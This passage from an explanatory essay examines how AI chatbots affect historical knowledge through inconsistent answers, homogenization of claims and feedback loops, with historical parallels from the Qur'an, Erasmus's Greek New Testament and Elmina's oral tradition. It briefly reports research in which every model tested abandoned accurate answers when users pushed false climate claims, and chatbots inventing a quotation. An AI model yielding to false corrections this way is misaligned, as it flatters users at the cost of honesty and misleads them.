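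Full Fact measured consistency more systematically in its 2026 benchmark, the ten-week daily test of 22 questions. The other four criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. To count as consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded. Fact checkers marked the answers by hand and found clear failures of consistency in only a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

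That is more reassuring than Waddington's experience, but the subjects differ. Full Fact asked about simple facts and British civic questions such as voter ID and asylum support, on which there is plenty of text. A model has much less text to draw on for one line in Goebbels's diary. Consistency can also conflict with timeliness, because a system that never changed its answers would be perfectly consistent but often out of date.

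### Telling a correction from a change

Whether a changed answer is a problem depends on why it changed. The three main cases call for different checks:

| What differs | Why the answer changes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Chance, or different pages from the same search | Put the question to one version many times on one day |
| The model version | The company has changed or replaced the model | Put the question to both versions many times |
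| The evidence | A new source or a correction has appeared | Read the source and see whether it supports the new answer |

The diary entry exists, so the loss of Waddington's reference to it was not a justified correction. Her account doesn't show whether chance or a change of model caused the loss.

A separate trial by Full Fact came closer to distinguishing changes caused by new information from changes caused by chance. From February 2026, it asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models initially treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, and all of those answered correctly after the article was published. A model that answered at random would also go from wrong to right a quarter of the time. But many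 of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that new information caused the change.

Other errors survived. After Full Fact exposed a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model correctly identified it as fake, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called it genuine. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI likewise said that the test did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. These are fair objections to treating the trial as a measure of what most people see. They also show that it is of little use to know only that an answer came from Gemini, since two versions under that name could give opposite answers on the same day. Full Fact couldn't tell which versions people were using in the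 apps. The buyer of a printed book could at least look for an edition and a date, although pirates sometimes faked them.

Grok at first attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok's corrected answer left out the quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

Waddington was right about Streicher, and ChatGPT accepted the correction, but a system may accept a false correction just as readily. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested eventually abandoned accurate answers when users challenged them. An apology from a system is therefore no evidence that its new answer is better.

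### Errors that stay in print

Defenders of AI answers can reply that fixed texts preserve mistakes. In 1631 the king's printers in London published a Bible in which the seventh commandment read "Thou shalt commit adultery". The authorities fined them and tried to destroy the edition, but some copies survive. *Webster's New International Dictionary* of 1934 contained the word "dord", supposedly meaning density. Someone had misread a chemistry editor's note that "D or d" could be an abbreviation for density. Another editor spotted the mistake in 1939, yet the publisher was still printing copies with "dord" in the 1940s. The chatbots that Full Fact tested sometimes corrected an error within days.

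The reply is a good one for readers who want the best current answer. The Tiv similarly complained that the officials' lists no longer described the groups they were living in. Fixing a text early can also give one version undeserved authority, as dictation did for some epic songs.

But a text can be corrected without losing its earlier versions. Wikipedia's editors change articles constantly, and the site normally keeps the old versions for readers to compare. The publisher of *Webster's* removed "dord", but anyone with a 1934 copy can still find it. A chatbot's corrected answer usually has no such history. People who asked Grok about Mamdani before the fact check got an invented quotation, and those who asked later could not see that the answer had changed. Full Fact could report the change because it had saved both answers.

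## Homogenization: when many versions become one

Readers without an earlier version of a text can still check it against a rival version, if one exists. When two chronicles give different dates for a battle, at least one must be wrong, and a historian knows to investigate the date. *Homogenization* is a fall in the number of effectively distinct versions or claims in circulation, where a version that hardly anyone sees adds very little to the count.

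The number of versions can fall for a good reason. In the Middle Ages, many people believed that the emperor Constantine had given the popes authority over the western Roman Empire. In 1440, the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the document recording this gift was a forgery. Almost everyone eventually accepted his view, but anyone can still read the forgery and Valla's argument and reopen the question.

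Homogenization also differs from bias, which is a lean in one direction. Ten newspapers that support the same party may print ten different sets of facts, while a balanced textbook leaves a country with one account of its past if every school uses it. Homogenization differs from error too, since twenty chronicles can give twenty different wrong dates for the same event.

A standard text can be more accurate than every text it replaces, but losing the old texts removes the means of checking it. Suppose three copies of a chronicle each contain 100 errors, all in different places. An editor compares them, finds 300 disagreements, settles 290 correctly and gets 10 wrong. The new text has a tenth as many errors as any of the old ones. A later editor can find the remaining 10 by going back to the 300 places, but only if the old copies survive, because nothing in the new text distinguishes the errors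 from the rest.

### One written text of the Qur'an

Muslims believe that the Qur'an is the word of God, which the prophet Muhammad received and recited over about 23 years. According to Islamic tradition, he died in 632 without leaving a standard written version. *Sahih al-Bukhari 4987*, a report in one of the main Sunni collections of traditions, explains why the third caliph, Uthman (ruled 644–656), had one made. Soldiers from Syria and Iraq were reciting the text differently on campaign, and Hudhayfa, a companion of the Prophet, begged Uthman to act before Muslims quarrelled over their scripture as Jews and Christians had. In the traditional account, Uthman borrowed written sheets from the Prophet's widow Hafsa and had a commission under Zayd ibn Thabit copy them. He then sent the copies to the provinces and ordered people to burn all other versions.

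In the 1970s some historians doubted this account, and John Wansbrough argued that the Qur'an reached its final form only in the ninth century. *Textual Criticism of the Quran* (van Putten, 2024) explains that the manuscripts now rule out so late a date. Radiocarbon tests date many of them to the seventh century. Their spelling also shows that all known manuscripts but one descend from a single written original. The phrase "the grace of God" occurs 23 times, and scribes could spell it in two ways without changing its meaning or sound. Early manuscripts consistently have the same spelling in the same verse, which people writing from memory or dictation could not have managed. Small differences between regional groups of manuscripts are consistent with four master copies, one each for Syria, Basra, Kufa and Medina.

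Van Putten thinks this evidence fits the traditional date of around 650. A few scholars prefer the reign of Abd al-Malik (685–705), and Stephen Shoemaker has questioned how reliable the radiocarbon dates are.

Uthman's text did not make recitation uniform. The early script had no vowel signs and often lacked the dots that distinguish similar consonants, so people could read the same letters aloud in different ways. Scholars eventually recognized ten reading traditions as canonical. Most of their differences concern pronunciation or grammar, but one vowel in the fifth chapter affects whether believers should wash or wipe their feet before prayer. Sunni and Shia Muslims still differ on this.

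The rival written versions fared worse, though some outlived the order to destroy them. The grammarian al-Farra', who died in 822, reported seeing readings in a copy of the version of Ibn Mas'ud, another companion of the Prophet. A century later, the historian al-Tabari used the wording of Ibn Mas'ud's rejected version to choose between two readings of a name in the standard text.

No copy of Ibn Mas'ud's version survives. Other writers quoted its differences from the standard text, but the quotations cover only a tiny part of the Qur'an, and nobody knows how many differences the writers missed. The only known manuscript of another version was found in the 1970s above a false ceiling in the Great Mosque of Sanaa in Yemen. Someone had scraped off the writing and copied the standard text over it. The older layer has its chapters in a different order and differs from the standard wording in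 hundreds of places. For example, where the standard text has God prescribing a law "for them", the older layer has "for the sons of Israel".

Uthman's commission may have chosen the best wording every time, but for most of the Quran, too little of the alternatives survives for historians to judge.

### Erasmus and the received text

Uthman ruled an empire and could enforce his text of the Quran. The Greek New Testament became uniform mainly because one printed edition reached the market first and cost less than its rival.

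The Basel printer Johann Froben published that edition in 1516. Its editor, the Dutch scholar Erasmus, worked in a hurry from a handful of manuscripts, most of them from the twelfth century or later. He had only one manuscript of the Book of Revelation, and its last leaf was missing, so he translated the closing verses back into Greek from the Latin Bible. In Greek manuscripts, one of these verses is a warning that God will take away a person's share in the tree of life. Latin Bibles had "book of life", probably because a scribe had once confused *ligno* ("tree") with *libro* ("book"). Erasmus's Greek therefore had "book", and so does the King James Bible of 1611.

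Spanish scholars had printed a Greek New Testament two years before Froben, but it did not go on sale until the early 1520s. It was part of a six-volume Bible, and the printer made only about 600 sets. By then Froben had printed roughly 3,300 copies of Erasmus's first two editions. Martin Luther used the second edition for his German translation, and William Tyndale based his English one on Erasmus's Greek. Later printers made some corrections but mostly reprinted the same text, since that was much cheaper than comparing manuscripts. In 1633 the Elzevir firm in Leiden assured buyers that they had "the text now received by all", and scholars still call it the *textus receptus*, or received text.

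Better evidence was available almost from the start. In 1533 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda sent Erasmus 365 readings from Codex Vaticanus, a fourth-century manuscript in the Vatican Library. Erasmus dismissed them because he believed someone had altered the manuscript to match the Latin. In 1707 John Mill of Oxford published some 30,000 variants from manuscripts, early translations and quotations, but he printed them below the received text, which he left unchanged. By then generations of churchgoers knew the wording by heart, and many regarded any change as an attack on scripture.

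The German scholar Karl Lachmann finally set the received text aside in 1831 and built an edition from ancient sources. In 1881 a revised English New Testament restored the phrase "tree of life".

This correction took about three centuries, but it was possible because nobody had set out to destroy the manuscripts, and thousands still exist. Printing had produced so many copies of one version that the others had little influence, much as copies of the favourite French romances far outnumbered those of the rest.

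### Measuring the diversity of claims

To test whether AI is having a similar effect, researchers need a measure that accounts for how common each claim is. A plain count of versions would treat "tree of life" and "book of life" as equal in 1700, even though few readers then saw "tree of life."

*Hill-Shannon diversity*, also from ecology, is an effective number like the one used earlier for medieval romances, but it gives rare items more weight. If *pᵢ* is the share of claim *i* among all the claims made, and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

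D = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

The part in brackets is the *entropy*, which measures uncertainty about the next claim. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power converts the entropy back into a number of claims.

Suppose people give four causes for a war, each a quarter of the time. The entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.386, and the score is *e* to that power, which is 4. If one cause instead has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.168 and the score to about 1.2. All four explanations still exist, but there is barely more variety than if everyone gave the same one.

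A score of 200 means twice the diversity of a score of 100. The formula doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

### Twenty-seven models and a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues applied this measure to 27 language models in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025). The models came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) and were released between November 2022 and August 2025, so all of them are now old. The 155 topics ranged from general ones such as democracy to people and events from 12 countries, including the Berlin Wall, the partition of India and the Soweto uprising.

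The measurement had four steps:

1. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic, such as a request for an essay. This produced 1.7 million answers.
2. Another language model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims.
3. Software grouped claims that implied each other, so that different wordings of one claim counted together.
4. The team cut the samples down until they covered similar shares of what each model would say about a topic, and then calculated the diversity. Otherwise the more varied models would have looked less diverse than they were, because a sample misses more of their rare claims.

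For comparison, they did the same with the top 40 Google results for each topic, collected on 1 January 2026.

| Source of the claims | Average Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|
| Models using only their training | about 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 web pages | 3,110 |

Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, and the largest jumps came with the newest models from Google and OpenAI, Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But the web pages scored 18.7% higher than GPT-5. The real gap is probably larger, because the pages covered a smaller share of the possible claims than the models' answers did.

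Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Relative to medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 points higher and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the most likely claims. Another possible reason is that small models make more mistakes, and the measure counts an invented claim as a distinct one. The false stories that two chatbots told about Setsuko's diary would have raised the score. Some of the web pages' extra variety may also be nonsense.

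Retrieval helped more with topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with topics about other countries. The gains were strongly correlated with how varied the search results were (0.73). The searches ran from the United States, which may have put pages from other countries at a disadvantage.

The team also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries tested, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones. For no country did they reflect the local articles significantly more. All the requests were in English, so this result applies to people who ask in English. Someone who asked in Korean about the Gwangju uprising of 1980, for example, might get more of the Korean account.

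The test covered only topics with reasonably developed English Wikipedia articles, so it left out obscure subjects, where a single account can most easily take over.

### Similar answers and similar ideas

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

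These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas score when they answer the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So some of the convergence is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request in similar language.

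Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Excluding answers that offered several metaphors, the Hill-Shannon diversity was 1.86, equivalent to fewer than two equally common metaphors. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had a sample of human answers. Schaeffer's team tried to collect one online but gave up because most of the submissions seemed to come from language models.

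The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement over whether models are becoming more diverse. When Wright and colleagues applied the similarity method to the model answers in their own study, most of the increase in diversity over time disappeared. They prefer to count claims because similarity scores can miss a contradiction. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added had a similarity of 0.94. This is a strong reason to count claims when studying history, because two accounts may use nearly the same words but disagree about who started the war.

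### Which ideas gain and which disappear

A diversity score doesn't identify what has gone missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) therefore compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further on examples and ratings. They worded a request for solutions to climate change in 64 ways, made each request 50 times, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

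The finished models gave a narrower range of answers. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the large finished models than for the small base models. Political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power all became less common. In answers from cheaper versions of leading commercial models, nuclear power became more common again, but economic alternatives were even rarer. In a similar test on poverty and homelessness, retraining workers and universal basic income came up more often, and reforming landlords' practices came up less.

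Part of this narrowing may be what users want. Many requests asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, which leaves little room to survey the options. Peter and colleagues accept that homogenization is not a problem in itself, since the same training makes answers less toxic and more accurate. Their tests also left out retrieval and the most capable models. None of these studies ran such a test on the causes of a historical event, but it would be easy to do. If the finished models all favoured diplomatic explanations of the First World War and rarely mentioned economic ones, readers could gradually lose sight of the economic explanations even if each answer was defensible.

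### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025) warns that language models threaten the plurality of collective memory. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) explores a version of this concern with an economic simulation. It defines *knowledge collapse* as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. This includes what Aleida Assmann described as forgetting through neglect.

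The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. It works as follows:

1. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something from the whole curve at full price, to learn from AI at a discount, or to do neither.
2. AI offers only the middle of the curve. In the standard version, it cuts off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre.
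3. Public knowledge is a smoothed picture of the 100 most recent things that people learned.
4. People earn more when they bring public knowledge closer to the truth. They notice which source has paid off and slowly adjust their choices.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes existing public knowledge for the full range of what there is to know.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 if AI has no price advantage. The gap is 0.22 if AI is 20% cheaper, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times as far from the truth, and 0.40 if AI is half price.

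These results depend heavily on the second and fifth steps. If AI cuts off only what lies more than two standard deviations from the centre, the effect is very small. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails but then stabilizes. People can also prevent much of the damage if they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable. The simulation therefore shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely one is.

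*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a different model, which starts from the fact that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them tailored advice, they may stop making the effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the outcome depends on how much less effort people would make, which the model's designers did not measure. Their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is also increasingly hard to defend.

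Newer models scored higher in the 27-model study, which suggests that AI doesn't always offer the same narrow range of mainstream material. Models released after GPT-5, the newest one tested, may already match the web pages if that improvement has continued. Retrieval can also help models reach rare material, as long as the pages they fetch are varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that even articles by human writers can narrow the record if the writers took their content from a model.

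Even if models improve, the pessimists can still be right about society as a whole. Most people who search the web open one page or none, so a single AI answer drawn from twenty pages may well give one person more claims than a search would. But a thousand searchers open different pages, so together they see much more than any one of them does. If they all read similar answers instead, the group may know less even though each person in it knows more.

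The received text fits Peterson's fifth step well. Each generation of readers grew up with Erasmus's wording and took it for the New Testament itself. But a few people can reverse the process, as Mill and Lachmann did by laboriously comparing sources that almost everybody else ignored. Peterson similarly recommends that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, somebody should read the book and report what the summary got wrong.

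## Feedback: when derived accounts return as evidence

Two books that agree are better evidence than one, unless one writer copied the other or both copied a third. *Feedback* happens when a derived account re-enters the record and people take it for independent evidence. It is harder to notice than homogenization, because the reader still has several sources and they agree. For example, after Erasmus translated the end of Revelation from Latin into Greek, a reader could have cited his Greek as evidence for the Latin it came from.

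### The king of Elmina

In 2001, people in Elmina, a town on the coast of Ghana, often told a visiting researcher the same story about their history. In the story, as *Watch the Waves of the Sea* (Holsey, 2011) recounts it, a Portuguese fleet landed there on 19 January 1482, and its captain, Diego d'Azambuja, asked King Kwamena Ansa for permission to build a permanent settlement. Ansa told him to watch the waves, which reach the shore and go back, and to do the same. The king let the Portuguese build what is now Elmina Castle only after they had asked repeatedly.

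The historian David Henige argued in *The Problem of Feedback in Oral Tradition* (1973) that Ansa had entered Elmina's tradition from print, not through five centuries of spoken memory. Portuguese chroniclers had named a local ruler, Caramansa, since the early sixteenth century. According to Holsey's summary of Henige's work, Ansa appears in Elmina's own king lists only from the 1920s and 1930s. In 1903 J. Rhule of Elmina wrote a long letter about the origins of his people and their neighbours, and he seemed to know nothing of such a king. One letter's omission proves little, but it fits the late date of the lists.

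The chroniclers disagreed even about whether Caramansa was a king. Rui de Pina wrote that the local people called him one, but João de Barros, writing 35 years later, described him only as the lord of a village. Henige thought that if Caramansa ruled any state, it was probably Fetu, not Elmina.

The colonial courts gave people a reason to borrow from books. The British governed the Gold Coast (now Ghana) through local chiefs, so officials had to decide who could succeed to a *stool* (a chief's office, named after the carved seat) and which stool ranked above another. A long history could win the case. In 1917 the paramount chief of Mankessim argued that the stool of Komenda was senior to that of Nkusukum because Komenda had had thirteen kings and Nkusukum only three. By that reasoning, every extra name on a list strengthened a stool's claim. Old European books could supply names, and many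 people on this coast could read them.

Henige found that many of the borrowings did not last. Others convinced the British and became the orthodox version. *Fieldwork, Orality, Text* (2011) adds that Henige's examples of printed sources entering spoken accounts included the Bible and the Qur'an as well as colonial books.

A borrowed account can still be true. The chiefs of Komenda put theirs together from several printed works, including one by Willem Bosman, a Dutchman who had written about the local wars of the 1690s as they happened. Because they drew on Bosman, the date their account implied for the founding of their stool was roughly right. But a historian who already had Bosman's book learned nothing more about the date from the chiefs.

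### Counting copies as one source

A reader in the 1920s could find the meeting with d'Azambuja in two respected histories, by John Mensah Sarbah (1906) and W. W. Claridge (1915), which looked like separate authorities. Henige traced both accounts to one book that James Clarke published in London in 1803, and Clarke had taken his account from Barros.

Suppose that two dates for a battle seem equally likely, and that a writer with independent information picks the right one four times out of five. If one writer gives a date, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second independent writer agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second writer copied the first, he would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Ten independent writers who agreed would make the odds more than a million to one, so a reader who mistakes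 ten copies of one account for independent ones will feel almost certain of the date when the odds are still only 4 to 1.

Sources can also be partly independent. If Claridge had checked Clarke's account against a Portuguese manuscript, his agreement would have been some evidence that Clarke was right, though weaker evidence than agreement from a writer who had never seen Clarke's account.

### How much of the web is machine-written

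AI systems make such copies easy to produce. For example, someone publishes a chatbot's reply as an article. A search engine indexes the article, and an AI system later retrieves it as a source for another answer. The reader sees the link and takes the article for independent support.

How often this can happen depends on how much machine-written text the web contains. Three recent studies give estimates:

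- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025.
- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took random English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web about once a month.
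- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026.

| Study | Which pages | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
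| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |

The two 35% figures agree less closely than they seem to. Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, says that only 10–15% of the pages had a publication date, and these are not a random sample.

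All three studies relied on detectors, which are programs that judge from the wording whether a language model had a hand in a text. One kind learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Another measures how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to write predictable text. Both kinds make mistakes, but if researchers know how often, they can correct the total. Let *f* be the share of pages that a detector flags, *a* the share of human pages that it flags wrongly and *s* the share of machine-written pages that it catches. The true share is then:

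(*f* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

The main detector in the study by Visokay and colleagues caught about 72% of machine-written English text in one standard test and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. They estimated the false-alarm rate from pages collected before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. If the detector flags 25% of English-only pages, the corrected estimate of the machine-written share is (0.25 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or about 30%. Their full method makes this correction separately for different languages, lengths and kinds of site.

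Visokay and colleagues also had to avoid counting one source twice. A third detector came from the same company as the main one. In the standard test, it missed 36% of the texts the main one had missed, but only 4% of those the main one had caught. Its agreement with the main detector therefore added little evidence, like Claridge's agreement with Sarbah, so they left the third detector out of the estimate.

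The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is worryingly large. Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share without correcting it. They also used a setting that raised fewer false alarms (about 1% on old pages) and so probably missed more lightly edited text. These differences help explain the gap but may not account for all of it. The real uncertainty in the 24% figure is therefore wider than the published margin of 22.9% to 24.4%.

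Machine-written text is least common on the sites where a historian might look for sources. Visokay and colleagues put it at about 6% of pages on American government (.gov) and university (.edu) domains, against 29.5% on .com. It is also rarer on sites that many other important sites link to. But the overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

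Machine-written text is also not always wrong. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's pages and the rate of factual errors, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed leaned towards believing that errors had become more common. They also found that AI pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. The average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both scores are low because the pages covered all kinds of subjects.

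### Machine-written pages as sources for answers

AI systems already cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI systems and ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could read. The detector flagged about 16% as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. In a trial on sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, the detector missed almost a third of the articles, so the true shares may be higher.

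*RAG Collapse* gives a much larger figure for ChatGPT, 39% of cited pages in January 2026 and 43% in June. It used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship. Its questions were also mostly about which products, places or people were best, and marketers write many articles to influence the answers. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal brand, the share was 21% in January and 27.5% in June. Neither study tested questions about history separately.

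One machine-written source does cover history. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its AI system writes. *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (Rahul M, 2026) describes tests by *The Guardian* in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on a few obscure or sensitive subjects, including the biography of a British historian. Heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content has also appeared in Claude's answers. Many of Grokipedia's early articles were adapted from Wikipedia's, so a statement that appears in both may come from a single source.

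*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulates what could happen as such pages multiply. The simulation started with 1,000 questions and ten real web pages for each. A cheap language model then wrote 20 more articles per question by combining some of the real pages, with instructions to make them rank well in searches. Machine-written articles took 68–76% of the top ten results, depending on the search method, when they made up half of the collection, and about 80% when they made up two-thirds. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed from its initial 68%.

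That stability helps a person who wants a correct answer today, but it also means that accuracy tests can't detect the problem. All 20 new articles came from the same ten pages, so they added no independent evidence, yet they pushed most of those pages out of sight. If one of the ten was wrong, a dozen articles might now repeat its mistake.

The experiments in *RAG Collapse* ran this loop for many rounds. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The experimenters then had it expand one or more of the answers into articles, which they added to the sources for the next round. When asked about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, ChatGPT at first named xQc in half of its answers and often named Ninja. After five rounds, every answer named exactly the same people, including xQc but not Ninja. When the experimenters repeated the whole process, the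 answers settled on a different set of names.

Of 1,528 such simulations, 79.6% ended with essentially identical answers, compared with the 2% to 32% that had begun that way, depending on the test. The models cited articles based on their own answers more often than chance would explain, and a single article was sometimes enough to make answers start converging. In the most realistic version, where the new articles competed with the originals in a search, about three-quarters of the simulations still converged.

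These experiments exaggerate the speed of the process, because nobody in them adds new human writing. Their questions also had no single correct answer. Accounts of the causes of a war might drift as the lists of favourites did, but a date would not. The most worrying result for historians is that chance determined which answers survived. Readers who found the same explanation everywhere would assume that the evidence favoured it, when it might have become dominant by chance in an early round.

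### Models trained on model output

Feedback can also work through training, since later models learn partly from what earlier ones wrote. Concern about this comes largely from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text the previous one had generated to replace them. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*. The damage was much smaller when they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round.

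Rare material is lost first, whatever its quality. *RAG Collapse* explains this with a die. If you roll it ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up, and a new die weighted to match those rolls would never show a 2. Similarly, if one text in a thousand mentions a certain massacre, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model that learns only from a sample that omits the massacre can't pass the fact on.

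But developers don't have to throw the old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. Their proof concerns linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, but the same arithmetic works for a plain average:

1. The first generation estimates a quantity from a batch of real measurements. Call its expected squared error *v*. It then produces a new batch of the same size, scattered around its own estimate.
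2. If the second generation uses only the new batch, it inherits the first error and adds a fresh one of the same size. After *n* generations of replacement, the error is *n* × *v*.
3. If each generation instead averages over all the batches so far, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the data. It therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/*n* of its own random error. Because the errors are squared, generation *n* adds *v*/*n*².
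4. The total is *v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²). However long this sum continues, it stays below π²/6, or about 1.645.

If the data are replaced, the error is therefore 10 times the original after ten generations and 100 times after a hundred. If the data accumulate, it is only about 1.55 times the original after ten generations and about 1.63 times after a hundred. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecules.

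The web is closer to accumulation, since most pages on it in 2026 are still human writing. But accumulation requires each generation of models to train on everything, which gets more expensive every time. *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, tested a compromise in which old and new data accumulate but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly and did not break down. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argued that several of the best-known collapse scenarios depend on conditions that no sensible developer would create.

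*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, shows by contrast that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can set a limit beyond which collecting more data no longer helps. So far, finished products show no visible decline. In the 27-model study of diversity, newer models mostly gave more varied answers than older ones, even though the web was filling with model output. Developers filter their data, which may be part of the reason.

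Average error is the wrong measure for collective memory, because a model can predict ordinary text as well as ever and still lose the contents of one parish register. Accumulation keeps the register in the training data, but after ten equal batches, the batch containing it is only a tenth of the data, and the rest may never mention it. Whether a model still learns what the register says then depends on how well it learns from rare examples, which the π²/6 result doesn't address. Keeping dated collections of human text would at least let developers give such material more weight.

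### Would a greater variety of models help?

If each model learned from different material, one might preserve what another had lost. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with small models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of one model. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written and divided it again for the next round. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

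A single model was best at the start because it had all the real text, but it later deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but then improved. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four did best, and with larger models the best group was 16. Mixing in 10% real text every round helped the single model most but did not remove the groups' advantage.

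Hodel and West suggest that text is more useful to a model that did not write it, because it contains something that model doesn't already have. They also point out that once the training text has become bad, a model that gets less of it suffers less damage, which could explain part of the result. Their sensitivity checks suggest that the amount of text can't explain the whole difference.

Even the larger models had only 350 million parameters, and the copies differed only in which random slice of Wikipedia they were trained on. Models trained on Korean newspapers and on Rwandan court records would differ far more, so the benefit could be greater. But these tests replaced most of the text every round, so they don't show how much variety would add if developers kept all the old data. Keeping that data already prevents most of the damage in the linear model.

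### Beliefs that go round through people

Elmina's tradition changed because people read books and then retold what they had read. Something similar could happen with chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes that models learn common beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users, who grow more confident and write the same beliefs down again. The next models learn from that writing. Each side's agreement serves as evidence for the other. Over time the range of beliefs could shrink, and a false belief could become very hard to dislodge.

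In simulations where language models played the users, the loop reduced diversity. Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The range of ideas in the users' own messages fell suddenly and stayed lower after some new versions came out.

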